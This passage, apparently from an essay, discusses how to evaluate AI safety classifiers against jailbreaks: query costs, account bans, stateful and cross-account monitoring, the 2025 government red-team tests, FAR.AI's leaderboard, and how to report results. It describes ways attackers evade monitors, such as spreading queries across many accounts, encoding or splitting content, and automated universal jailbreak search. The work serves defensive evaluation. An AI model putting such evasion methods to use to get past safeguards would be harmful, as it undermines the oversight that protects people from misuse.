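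Withholding scores means the attacker has to pay for more queries and the provider has more chances to notice him. *Mirage* (2026) makes the second point about a different secret, the text that other users have recently sent to a shared server, which an attacker can try to guess from response times. Each probe reveals at most a few bits of a much larger secret, so the attacker has to send a long series of related probes, which no ordinary user would. An attacker who sees only a safety classifier's decisions has the same problem, and many of his probes also trigger the classifier.

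This is why the total number of queries is a poor measure of cost. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose counting flagged queries separately:

cost = *Q*<sub>total</sub> × *c*₀ + *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> × *c*<sub>flagged</sub>.

Here *Q*<sub>total</sub> is the total number of queries, and *Q*<sub>flagged</sub> is the number of those that are flagged. Every query has a small cost *c*₀, such as a fee. A flagged query has an additional cost *c*<sub>flagged</sub>, which is usually much larger because the provider may slow down or suspend the account, and the attacker then has to get another.

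Suppose posting an advert on the ticket site costs a penny, and each flag costs the seller an average of £2 in lost accounts. One attack method takes 1,000 posts, of which 900 are flagged, while another takes 5,000 posts, of which 100 are flagged.

| | Posts | Flags | Cost if flags are free | Cost at £2 a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 1,000 | 900 | £10 | £1,810 |
| Second method | 5,000 | 100 | £50 | £250 |

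Reporting only total queries makes the first method look five times cheaper, when it costs about seven times as much. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both total and flagged queries, because the cost of a flag varies between systems and is hard to estimate. Readers can then calculate the total cost using their own figures for a flag.

The number of flags also depends on test conditions. Testers whose accounts are exempt from bans have no reason to avoid flags. An attacker with an ordinary account does, and he may find a method that takes more queries but raises fewer flags. The flag count from one test therefore does not establish a minimum for every attacker.

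### Defences that work across many requests

A flag hinders an attacker only if the provider acts on it. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the paper behind UK AISI's announcement, Davies and colleagues conclude that their attack is hard to stop by judging each interaction separately. Because the attack raises many flags while it runs, they recommend monitoring batches of traffic as well.

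The simplest defence of this kind is a rate limit. At 500 requests a day, 660,000 queries would take one account more than three and a half years, but 200 accounts could send them in a week. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Spread over 24,000 accounts, 660,000 queries come to fewer than 28 each, which no sensible rate limit would catch. But few attackers have the resources of an AI company, and a rate limit is probably a real obstacle to someone working alone with a handful of accounts.

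A provider can also look for suspicious patterns in an account's queries. Researchers developed this idea for image classifiers, where an attacker typically submits many slightly different versions of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes cancelling an account as soon as its sequence of queries looks like an attack. Such systems compare each new query with stored ones, and reject the query or ban the account if the query is too similar to an earlier one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that one such system, Blacklight, reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

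Attackers then adapted to these monitors, as they had to the classifiers themselves. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that adaptive attackers can keep their queries just different enough to escape a similarity threshold, and that harmless queries are sometimes unexpectedly similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical but harmless. It also notes that an attacker with several accounts can evade any defence that checks each account separately. Such a monitor is itself a classifier with a threshold, so it needs a defence-aware test as much as the classifier it protects.

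Looking across accounts is harder. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied it for a related problem, in which someone uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. He inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts into real chatbot traffic, with each account sending no more than a typical user. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

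Such a monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group that week, because ordinary users also behave alike. A homework deadline, for instance, can send hundreds of students to the same problems. Khilar's campaigns made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts under observation. When he reduced the share to 2.5% or less, no detector both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms at the intended rate. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would make up only 0.05%.

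An attacker probing a safety classifier may be easier to find than someone collecting ordinary answers, whose queries don't raise flags. Suppose 1% of innocent accounts get at least one flag in a week. If the provider looks only at flagged accounts, the attacker's 50 accounts make up nearly 5% of about 1,050. That share is above the range where Khilar's detectors failed, though his results come from a different kind of attack and may not apply here.

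Adding up evidence over time works only if each piece contains some evidence. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that keeps a running total of how harmful each turn of a conversation looks and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of those and in 15% of the others, though some of the others may have been failed attacks, where an alarm wasn't necessarily a mistake. The individual turns looked polite and harmless, so the running total stayed low. A provider that counts flags will have the same trouble with an attacker whose attempts rarely trigger any.

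Providers can also reduce what each reply gives away. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, whichever component refuses, and running every request through all the stages so that the response time doesn't reveal which stage blocked it. The second measure uses computing power on requests the system has already decided to refuse. *Mirage* avoids similar extra computation in its own setting by delaying fast replies until a slow one would have arrived, and a provider could perhaps do the same with refusals. To make attacks harder to transfer, McKenzie and colleagues suggest not releasing models closely related to the safeguard model, either as downloads or through a public moderation service.

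If every refusal is identical and gives no reason, a programmer whose harmless request is blocked can't tell whether to reword it, apply for special access or report a mistake. Stating the policy category is a reasonable compromise, since it helps the programmer and reveals little to an attacker. Naming the component that blocked the request would reveal more while barely helping the programmer.

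Providers also can't hide whether an attack succeeded, because an attacker who gets the prohibited answer can read it. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers therefore always gives attackers at least "blocked" or "allowed" as feedback, and UK AISI's testers needed no more than that.

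## What a test with inside access shows about outside attackers

Testers in a defence-aware test usually have access that outside attackers lack, so the developer has to work out what the result shows about those attackers.

### Four possible results

The testers may or may not have inside access, and the defence may break or hold. It counts as broken if testers working within the agreed budget get prohibited answers more often than the developer claimed they could.

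| | The defence broke | The defence held |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had no inside access | Outsiders with similar skill and a similar budget can break it | These testers found no way through, but others might, especially if they learn more about the defence |
| Testers had inside access | A working attack exists, but outsiders may or may not be able to find it or use it | Outsiders with similar skill and a similar budget will probably fail, if the testers searched well |

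The best result for a developer is a defence that holds against testers with inside access, though how good that result is depends on how much the access helped them. The worst is a break by testers who had no inside access.

Suppose half of all ticket filters are weak. Teams with the design document beat 80% of weak filters, teams without it beat 30%, and both beat 5% of strong ones. If a team without the document fails, the chance that the filter is weak falls from 50% to 42% (0.70/(0.70 + 0.95)). If a team with the document fails, it falls to 17% (0.20/(0.20 + 0.95)). But if the document were useless, and teams with it also beat only 30% of weak filters, their failure would lower the chance only to 42%.

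### If insiders fail, will outsiders fail too?

It is tempting to reason that if people with the design document and live scores couldn't break a defence, people without them have no chance. Written out, the argument is:

1. With the same budget and the same options, the best attack open to an insider works at least as well as the best attack open to an outsider.
2. The testers came close to the best attack open to them.
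3. Outsiders have no larger budget than the testers, and no options that the testers lacked.
4. The testers failed.
5. Therefore outsiders will fail.

Premise 1 holds because the best possible attacker can always ignore extra information *k*. If S* is this attacker's success rate, then S*(*K* + *k*, *F*, *B*) ≥ S*(*K*, *F*, *B*). *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls test results that break this rule "hardness inversion". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed such results as a warning sign.

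Premise 2 is much weaker, because real testers have limited time and imagination. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's team found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, the team combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and this worked about half the time. If the team had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have reported that the product withstood the test. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

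A list of known weaknesses helps testers find related ones quickly, but it may also draw them away from places the developer never thought of. An ideal attacker would correct for this, but a team with two weeks may not.

Premise 3 fails if there are many outsiders. Suppose an inside team has a 60% chance of finding a serious weakness, and each of 300 outsiders has a 1% chance. If they search independently, the chance that at least one outsider finds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the participants together beat every scenario, including those that a search program with access to scores failed to beat. The testers' budget should therefore be compared with the combined budget of everyone who might attack, at least if one success is enough to do the damage.

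Outsiders may also have options that the testers' rules excluded. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for classifying images of handwritten digits. It had survived many attempts by researchers, who often had full access to the model but could change each pixel only slightly. When Gilmer and colleagues changed the background as much as they liked, leaving the digit readable, the defence failed every time. A cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, used no knowledge of the model and needed a median of six queries. An outsider could easily have beaten a defence that had held against insiders who were limited to slight changes.

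### Finding an attack and using it

Suppose the owners of the ticket filter hire a tester and show her the filter's scores. After 400 drafts, she has a wording that gets any advert for counterfeit tickets through. A seller who sees only "blocked" might have needed many thousands of drafts to find it. But if somebody gives him the wording, he can use it on his first attempt, because the tester needed the scores only to find it.

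Some attacks need scores every time. If the tester has to run a new search for each advert, a seller can't use her method without also getting the scores. A universal jailbreak is dangerous partly because its user doesn't need to run a search.

Outsiders could get an attack found with inside access either by discovering it themselves or through a leak, so showing that they couldn't have discovered it rules out only one route. If they have a chance *d* of discovering it within a year and a chance *l* of getting it through a leak, and the two are independent, the chance that they have it is 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *l*). With *d* = 5% and *l* = 20%, that comes to 24%, and a developer who considers only discovery would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly five.

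A useful test report can leak because it has several readers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, published a redacted account of the jailbreaks it found in July 2026. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the companies concerned received the full version, and government bodies, other developers and established researchers can request it. Sharing the full version makes repairs more likely but carries some risk that the details spread further.

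Keeping reports private can also leave a weakness open even when several people know about it. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies have inconsistent channels for reporting jailbreaks, that confidentiality agreements suppress publication, and that researchers may fear punishment because probing for harmful answers breaks the companies' usage rules.

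A leaked attack may not work for long. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to do badly because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they built new versions from the same ideas. A developer who blocks a leaked text therefore stops people who can only copy it, but not those who understand why it worked.

A tester can easily check whether outsiders can use an attack by running the finished attack from an ordinary account, without access to scores, on requests that played no part in the search. Checking whether outsiders could have discovered the attack is harder because it requires new testers who have no inside access and haven't heard about it. If these testers fail, that is only weak evidence that others would fail too.

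### The government tests of 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of letting government testers attack their safeguards. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and both UK AISI and CAISI tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The details below come from OpenAI's account and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). UK AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

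| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Design details and internal policy guidance | Architecture, known weaknesses, internal reports, and a detailed policy with specific prohibited requests |
| Feedback | The monitoring models' written reasoning | Live classifier scores |
| Versions to attack | Unreleased prototypes and models with some guardrails removed | Unreleased prototypes and models with every level of protection, from none to full |
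| Bans | Switched off | Not mentioned |

The range of versions lets testers first develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to one layer of defence at a time. An outsider has to beat all the layers at once, and often can't tell which one stopped the attack.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing its products, its enforcement and how it trained its classifiers. It also kept a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks, some found by hand and others automatically, to measure whether its monitors were improving.

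Some of the weaknesses were in the product's configuration rather than in the classifiers. These faults let harmful content go in or come out without triggering moderation. UK AISI found them by testing the product from end to end. A team that studied only a classifier's scores would have missed them, because content that bypasses the classifier is never scored.

Anthropic's testers found several kinds of weakness. Text hidden in an exchange could cause an early classifier to misinterpret the content. Encoding harmful content or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces could disguise it. The testers also built an automated system that turned a fairly ineffective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic patched the hidden-text weakness and improved its detection of disguised content. In response to one sophisticated universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards, because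 patching that one attack would have left related ones open. When it published its account, it was still using the automated system's result to improve its defences.

Anthropic says live scores let the testers refine their attacks and target their exploration better. This is plausible, given how much scores can shorten a search, but neither company reported a comparison with similar testers who lacked access. The results don't show how many of these weaknesses the testers would have found without that access.

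Some indirect evidence comes from a public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, in which participants without inside access also succeeded with ciphers, substituted words and hidden instructions. Outsiders can evidently think of these kinds of attack, even if they couldn't have found the specific ones that the government testers did. Inside access probably mattered more for attacks that the testers tailored to particular parts of the defence.

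OpenAI concludes that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to discover, because those users lack this access. That is reasonable, but an outsider who obtained one of the finished universal jailbreaks could use it without seeing the monitors' reasoning.

According to OpenAI, finding a universal attack on the whole system by the end of the period took sophisticated techniques and raised many flags. UK AISI considered the system substantially stronger than before. These are meaningful improvements, though OpenAI, whose product was being tested, reported both judgements.

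Such access depends on the developer's consent. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although UK AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5. The British government said its collaboration with Anthropic continues, and neither side has said whether UK AISI will receive the model later. Private organisations also do this work. Gleave says FAR.AI, which he leads, tests unreleased models for many developers. A 2025 test is of limited help in judging a 2026 classifier, so a developer that stops giving testers access soon loses the benefit of earlier tests.

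### Two tests from outside

Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge in which anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by Constitutional Classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post on *Constitutional Classifiers*, 13,960 people tried, and 339 of them got past at least one question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one entrant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline.

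Nearly 14,000 people found one clear universal jailbreak between them. A specialist team is far more skilled than a random sample of them, but the result illustrates how an attack that almost everyone misses can still be found when enough people look.

An earlier bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, but this doesn't show that the earlier classifiers were stronger. If people find universal jailbreaks at random at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours, they will find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time. The two tests also differed. The bounty hunters had to get answers to ten questions instead of eight, and their version of the classifiers was too costly and refused too many harmless requests for practical use.

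Participants in the challenge had no inside access in the usual sense, but an automated grader gave them feedback that real attackers lack, on whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. Anthropic points out that someone who wanted a weapon would have to check an answer by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the defence. A real attacker, however, can take longer than a week.

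FAR.AI's test compared companies by running the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models through the interfaces that ordinary programmers use. Timm and colleagues built the attacks by combining 67 jailbreak techniques, which they collected mostly from public sources. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyber attacks.

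| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay. The $14,200 figure, from FAR.AI's press release *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026), is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists.

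Skill made a large difference even though nobody had inside access. Against Grok, 77% of expert attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of random ones, and against Gemini the figures were 46% and 1.8%. But expert and random attacks tended to succeed on the same models and in the same areas (rank correlation 0.93), so Timm and colleagues think the experts mostly exploited the same weak points more effectively. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave suggests that people are still better than automated searches at recognising a pattern that will work widely.

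FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore come from attackers who had no inside access and didn't learn from their failures. They are good evidence that copying and mixing known jailbreaks no longer works on these two models, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps adjusting. UK AISI needed hundreds of thousands of queries to beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier classifiers, and FAR.AI ran no test resembling that search.

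The scoring was also stricter in practice than its 75% threshold. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated scorer with human judgements, it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those average error rates apply to every attack, an attack that works on a share *r* of requests has a recorded success rate of 0.764*r* + 0.023(1 − *r*), which reaches 75% only when *r* is about 98%. The test therefore probably missed some attacks that worked on most requests, perhaps including a few against the models with no recorded universal jailbreaks. The gap between the models is far too large for scoring errors to explain.

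An outside attacker can also choose which model to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, argues that someone refused by one model will probably try others. A test of one company's classifier, however well informed the testers are, measures how hard it is to misuse that company's model, but not how hard it is to get the same help elsewhere.

### How many accounts would an attack need?

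Bans force an attacker to spread a search across many accounts. As a rough estimate, suppose an attacker needs 10,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak, and the provider flags half of them and suspends an account after 20 flags. The search raises 5,000 flags and uses up 5,000/20 = 250 accounts, each lasting about 40 queries. A tester who is exempt from bans could run the same search from one account.

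The figure of 250 rests on several assumptions:

- The provider suspends the account immediately after the twentieth flag, and old flags don't expire.
- The attacker can open new accounts freely, and the provider doesn't recognise them as his.
- What he learns on one account is still useful on the next, so the classifier hasn't changed in the meantime.
- He uses the same method as a tester who had no reason to avoid flags.

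Changing these assumptions can move the answer a long way:

| Situation | Accounts needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 250 |
| The provider recognises and blocks half of the new accounts before they send anything | 500 |
| Suspension is slow, and each account sends 400 queries first | 25 |
| The attacker finds a quieter method that takes 20,000 queries but has only 2% of them flagged | 20 |

Having to open 250 accounts might well stop someone working alone, particularly if each account needs a separate phone number or payment card, but it wouldn't stop an organisation that already runs thousands. A provider can learn which situation it is in by telling testers how its bans work and asking them to attack with bans switched on.

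Bans help much less once an attacker has a working universal jailbreak. It gets past the classifier most of the time, so its user raises few flags and may never reach the 20 that trigger a ban. Someone who got the jailbreak from another person also didn't need the 250 accounts to search for it. OpenAI's argument that monitoring would probably catch anyone developing such an attack is therefore weaker for people who only receive it. The provider may still catch them later by reviewing answers offline.

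### An attack exists, but at what price?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every prompt. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that the proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that any sufficiently rich set of mathematical rules leaves some questions undecided. The proof presumably assumes that the system must remain useful, because a guardrail could stop every prompt by refusing everything.

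The proof does not show how to find the prompt. Like a password, an attack can exist and still be too hard to find. Vassilev says he aims to make finding new attacks take more resources than attackers have. He recommends constant testing, an update after each discovery, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

If Vassilev is right, a developer already knows before any test that its defence can be broken. The test can show how much work breaking it takes. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that UK AISI has broken every leading model it tested, but that for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A record of only whether each defence broke would not show this 42-fold increase.

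Testers with inside access usually need less effort to defeat a classifier than outsiders do, so their effort is best treated as a rough lower estimate of an outsider's. If informed testers needed 7 hours, an equally skilled outsider would probably need longer, but nobody can say how much longer without testing people who lack the access. The estimate can still be too high if the testers overlooked an easy attack.

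### How realistic should the attacker be?

Some researchers think that tests with very well-informed attackers are now done out of habit and have little connection to real threats. Gilmer and colleagues examined the large literature on slightly altered images and found no convincing case in which a real attacker would need an alteration too small to see. A popular example was a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could more easily knock the sign over, and that a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

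Preparing for an unlikely attacker can also make a system worse for everyone else. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a hardened image classifier made more mistakes on ordinary pictures than an unhardened one. It was the better choice only if attackers would be present at least 7.1% of the time. (For a classifier that guards against weapons misuse, the break-even share would be far lower, because one missed attack could do much more harm than one mistaken refusal.)

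In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) support the criticism with real-world evidence. They searched a database of AI incidents and found none in which attackers had used the mathematical methods common in research. They then looked at a commercial detector of phishing websites, fake pages designed to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and in a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks that were decades old.

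This evidence is suggestive, but it is limited by how the pages were selected. An attacker who had computed exactly how to fool the detector would have produced a page that it confidently passed, so that page wouldn't be among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues address whether real attackers compute gradients in the slides for their 2023 conference talk, and say they can't prove it yet.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts alone would not show that the winners took longer, and the researchers found that hardly any papers measured human effort. They argue that attackers choose the method that works with the fewest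 resources, and that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge.

Researchers still rely on their argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it in a study of systems that detect intruders on computer networks. The paper concludes that attacks using a model's internals are impractical against these systems, partly because outsiders can't query them freely. That reason doesn't apply to a public chatbot, which anyone can query.

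The main argument for using well-informed test attackers is that weaker tests have often been wrong. Nasr and colleagues' results are one example, and even Gilmer and colleagues end by warning that researchers had later defeated at least 18 published defences. An outsider may also know more next year than today. And for weapons misuse, the most capable attackers may matter more than the typical one. A spam filter does its job if it stops most spammers, but a single capable group that gets past a weapons classifier could cause a disaster.

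Gilmer and colleagues quote earlier advice that designers should assume they can keep very little secret, but should also measure how much each piece of information helps an attacker, because a test that assumes the attacker knows everything may be too pessimistic. For a classifier that guards against severe harm, I would start with fully informed testers, so that the developer can fix the weaknesses they find before anyone else finds them. The simple attackers whom Apruzzese and colleagues describe are a reason to add a second test without inside access. The first test is still relevant to these attackers, because someone who only knows how to paste text can use a jailbreak that an expert wrote.

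## How to report results that needed internal scores

Suppose testers attack the ticket filter while watching its live scores, and get 45% of their prohibited adverts through. If the owners announce that "45% of attacks succeed", some readers will conclude that nearly half of the counterfeiters on the site beat the filter, even though the testers had much more to work with than a seller has. Others will dismiss the result as unrealistic because sellers never see the scores. But a seller may be able to use the testers' finished adverts without any scores. The owners can prevent both mistakes by describing the testers' access, repeating the test with less access, and trying the finished attack without scores.

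### What to state

Readers need nine details to interpret the 45%. The ticket filter's owners might give them like this:

| Detail | The owners' entry |
|---|---|
| Security claim | A seller who has read the public rules and sees only "blocked" or "allowed" gets at most 5% of prohibited adverts through, using 5,000 queries |
| Access | Public rules, design documents, live scores |
| Use of scores | The testers used scores to guide the search and to choose the final adverts |
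| Budget | One team of two people, 40 hours, 5,000 queries |
| Flags | 3,100 |
| Enforcement | Off; the site normally suspends an account after 20 flags |
| Version | Filter 3.2, threshold 0.7, first week of May |
| Success | The filter allows the advert, and two people agree that it still offers counterfeit tickets |
| False alarms | 0.1% of 10,000 ordinary messages, at the same threshold |

The entry on the use of scores is easy to get wrong because recording scores is different from using them to guide the search. If the owners record scores that the testers never see, the testers still have decision-only access. The owners can study the scores afterwards and may learn, for instance, that 30 of the blocked adverts scored between 0.70 and 0.72. But if an engineer reads the scores during the test and tells the team which draft came closest, the scores have guided the search. They have also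 guided it if the testers write 40 drafts without looking at any scores and then submit the one with the lowest score.

Testers may also see a number that doesn't come from the classifier. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. In the example, testers submit the answers they extract to a grader, which rates each one from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). The testers see this grade, which a real attacker would not, but neither of them sees the classifier's score.

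Clymer and colleagues let testers submit as often as once every five minutes without penalty. They also consider a harder version, with a heavy penalty for each wrong submission, and an easier one, in which testers know the right answers in advance. The same classifier could have a different success rate under each set of rules, so the entry for success should state what the testers knew about the answers.

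The owners have to measure the false-alarm rate at the same settings they use for the attack test. If they run the attacks at a threshold of 0.5 but normally use 0.7, they have tested a stricter filter than the one the site uses.

Naming the access levels that nobody tested also helps. Reš and colleagues do this well for AlcaTRAz and explain why leaving out informed attackers matters. The attack that did best against their defence was an automated search, the kind an informed attacker would most likely adapt.

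### A worked report

To find out how much the scores contributed, the owners hire four similar teams and give each a different level of access. Each team has 5,000 queries to develop an attack on practice adverts. All four teams then apply their attacks to the same 200 adverts, which none of them has seen.

| Access | Adverts that got through, of 200 | Success rate | Increase over the row above |
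|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge or feedback | 2 | 1% | |
| Public rules, and "blocked" or "allowed" | 10 | 5% | 4 points |
| Design documents as well | 24 | 12% | 7 points |
| Live scores as well | 90 | 45% | 33 points |

The last column gives the access effects. The first effect combines the public rules and the feedback, and the owners can't tell how much each contributed. The 33 points are the effect of live scores on a team that already has the design documents.

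If the 200 adverts are a random sample of the adverts the owners care about, the 95% confidence interval for the last rate is 38% to 52%. The interval for the 33-point effect is roughly 25 to 41 points.

The owners' security claim was about a seller with the access in the second row. The team with that access got exactly 5% through, with an interval of 2.4% to 9.0%, so the test neither refutes the claim nor gives it much support. The 45% result doesn't refute the claim either, because the team that achieved it had access that the claim excludes. But the claim covers only sellers who develop their own attack, and a seller might get the testers' attack from someone else.

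The owners therefore run a replay. During the test, the team with live scores had written two versions of each final advert, checked both scores, and submitted the lower-scoring one. In the replay, somebody outside the team posts only the first version of each advert, from an ordinary account that shows no scores. This time, 84 of the 200 adverts (42%) get through.

The replay splits the 33 points into two parts. Without scores, the finished attack still does 30 points better than the attack from the team that had only documents and decisions. The scores were worth those 30 points during the search, and only 3 more when the team came to use the attack. (The owners could have worked out the 84 from their logs, but posting from an ordinary account also checks that the live site behaves like the test copy.)

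If only 26 adverts had got through in the replay, the conclusion would have been that the team needed live scores for almost every advert, and that a seller who obtained its method would gain little. Readers can't tell that result from the actual one if a test report gives only the 45% figure.

The replay also gives a rough idea of what enforcement would do. The filter blocked 116 of the 200 adverts, or 58%. If accounts are suspended after 20 flags, bans would slow the seller down, but each account using this attack would still last for about 34 adverts, of which about 14 would get through.

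A fair summary needs only three sentences:

> Testers with the design documents, live scores and 5,000 queries got 45% of prohibited adverts past filter 3.2, compared with 12% for a similar team without the scores and 5% for a team with a seller's normal access. When someone posted the finished adverts from an ordinary account, without scores, 42% got through. Account suspension was off during the search, and only one team tested each level of access, so the test can't show how likely a seller is to find this attack.

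"Nearly half of attacks beat the ticket filter" would be a misleading summary. The second row supports "under realistic conditions, the filter stops 95% of attacks", but that summary would also be misleading because it leaves out an attack that works 42% of the time from an ordinary account.

### What to count

The interval of 38% to 52% describes how well one attack works on new adverts. It doesn't account for the role of luck in finding the attack, because one team found it once.

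Suppose the owners hire four more teams with the same access and budget as the team that had live scores. The five teams' attacks get 45%, 10%, 62%, 8% and 50% of the adverts through, an average of 35%. Treating all 1,000 results as independent gives an interval of 32% to 38%. But each team's 200 results depend on the one attack it found. An interval based on the five teams' rates runs from about 5% to 65%.

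Three of the five teams found an attack that worked on at least 40% of the adverts. The 95% interval for the chance that another such team would do so is roughly 15% to 95%. Trying each attack on 2,000 adverts instead of 200 would hardly narrow the interval, but having more teams search for attacks would. If 12 of 20 teams succeeded, the interval would be 36% to 81%.

Comparing access levels also requires many searches. Suppose five teams without scores all failed to find an attack this good. If scores made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the group with scores one time in 12, so this result is only weak evidence that scores help teams find strong attacks.

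What the owners should count depends on what they want to claim:

| Claim | What to count |
|---|---|
| A working attack exists | One confirmed success is enough |
| The finished attack works on new requests | Requests that played no part in the search |
| Someone with this access and budget would find such an attack | Independent searches |

Clymer and colleagues also draw a separate curve for each tester, showing how many harmful requests the tester got answered over time, before combining the curves. The separate curves show whether one exceptional tester produced most of the successes.

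A test with no successes still gives an upper limit. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

After 1,000 failures, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3%. This reasoning applies to results such as FAR.AI's, where two models had no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations of known techniques.

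The limit applies only to the kind of attack the testers sampled. If a program assembles attacks at random from a list of 67 techniques, the result gives no limit for a technique that isn't on the list, or for an expert who chooses the combinations. The attempts must also be independent. If the 1,000 attacks are 50 variations on each of 20 ideas, and the variations on an idea all work or all fail, there are effectively only 20 attempts and the limit rises to about 14%.

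An upper limit of 0.3% on the success rate may not be reassuring, even if it is correct. If the real rate were that high, another 1,000 random attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, and someone who needs only one universal jailbreak could run the program again. The owners should report the limit together with the cost of an attempt.

### What the guidance asks for

Much of the checklist above has a counterpart in advice that several bodies have published on testing safeguards. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) has five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough. UK AISI suggests naming the attackers and the assumptions in the first step, which would cover the security claim and part of the entry on access. It also recommends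 that third parties gather or assess the evidence.

The five steps don't include comparing testers with different access, so a developer could complete all of them and still publish only the 45%.

Clymer and colleagues say that testers should have at least as much information about the safeguards as the attackers, and at least as many resources. Testers may search the internet for jailbreaks and even buy them on black markets. This rule makes developers less likely to underestimate the risk. But it also allows testers to use live scores, so the final estimate may be based on attackers who are far better informed than the real ones. Clymer and colleagues warn more generally that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf".

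The proposed test gives testers a reason to avoid flags without wasting their time on suspended accounts. Testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them whenever they would have lost one and adds a penalty to their recorded time. The size of the penalty is based on how long it takes to get a new account, which a separate team measures. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends the same general approach, because testing every safeguard at once is often impractical.

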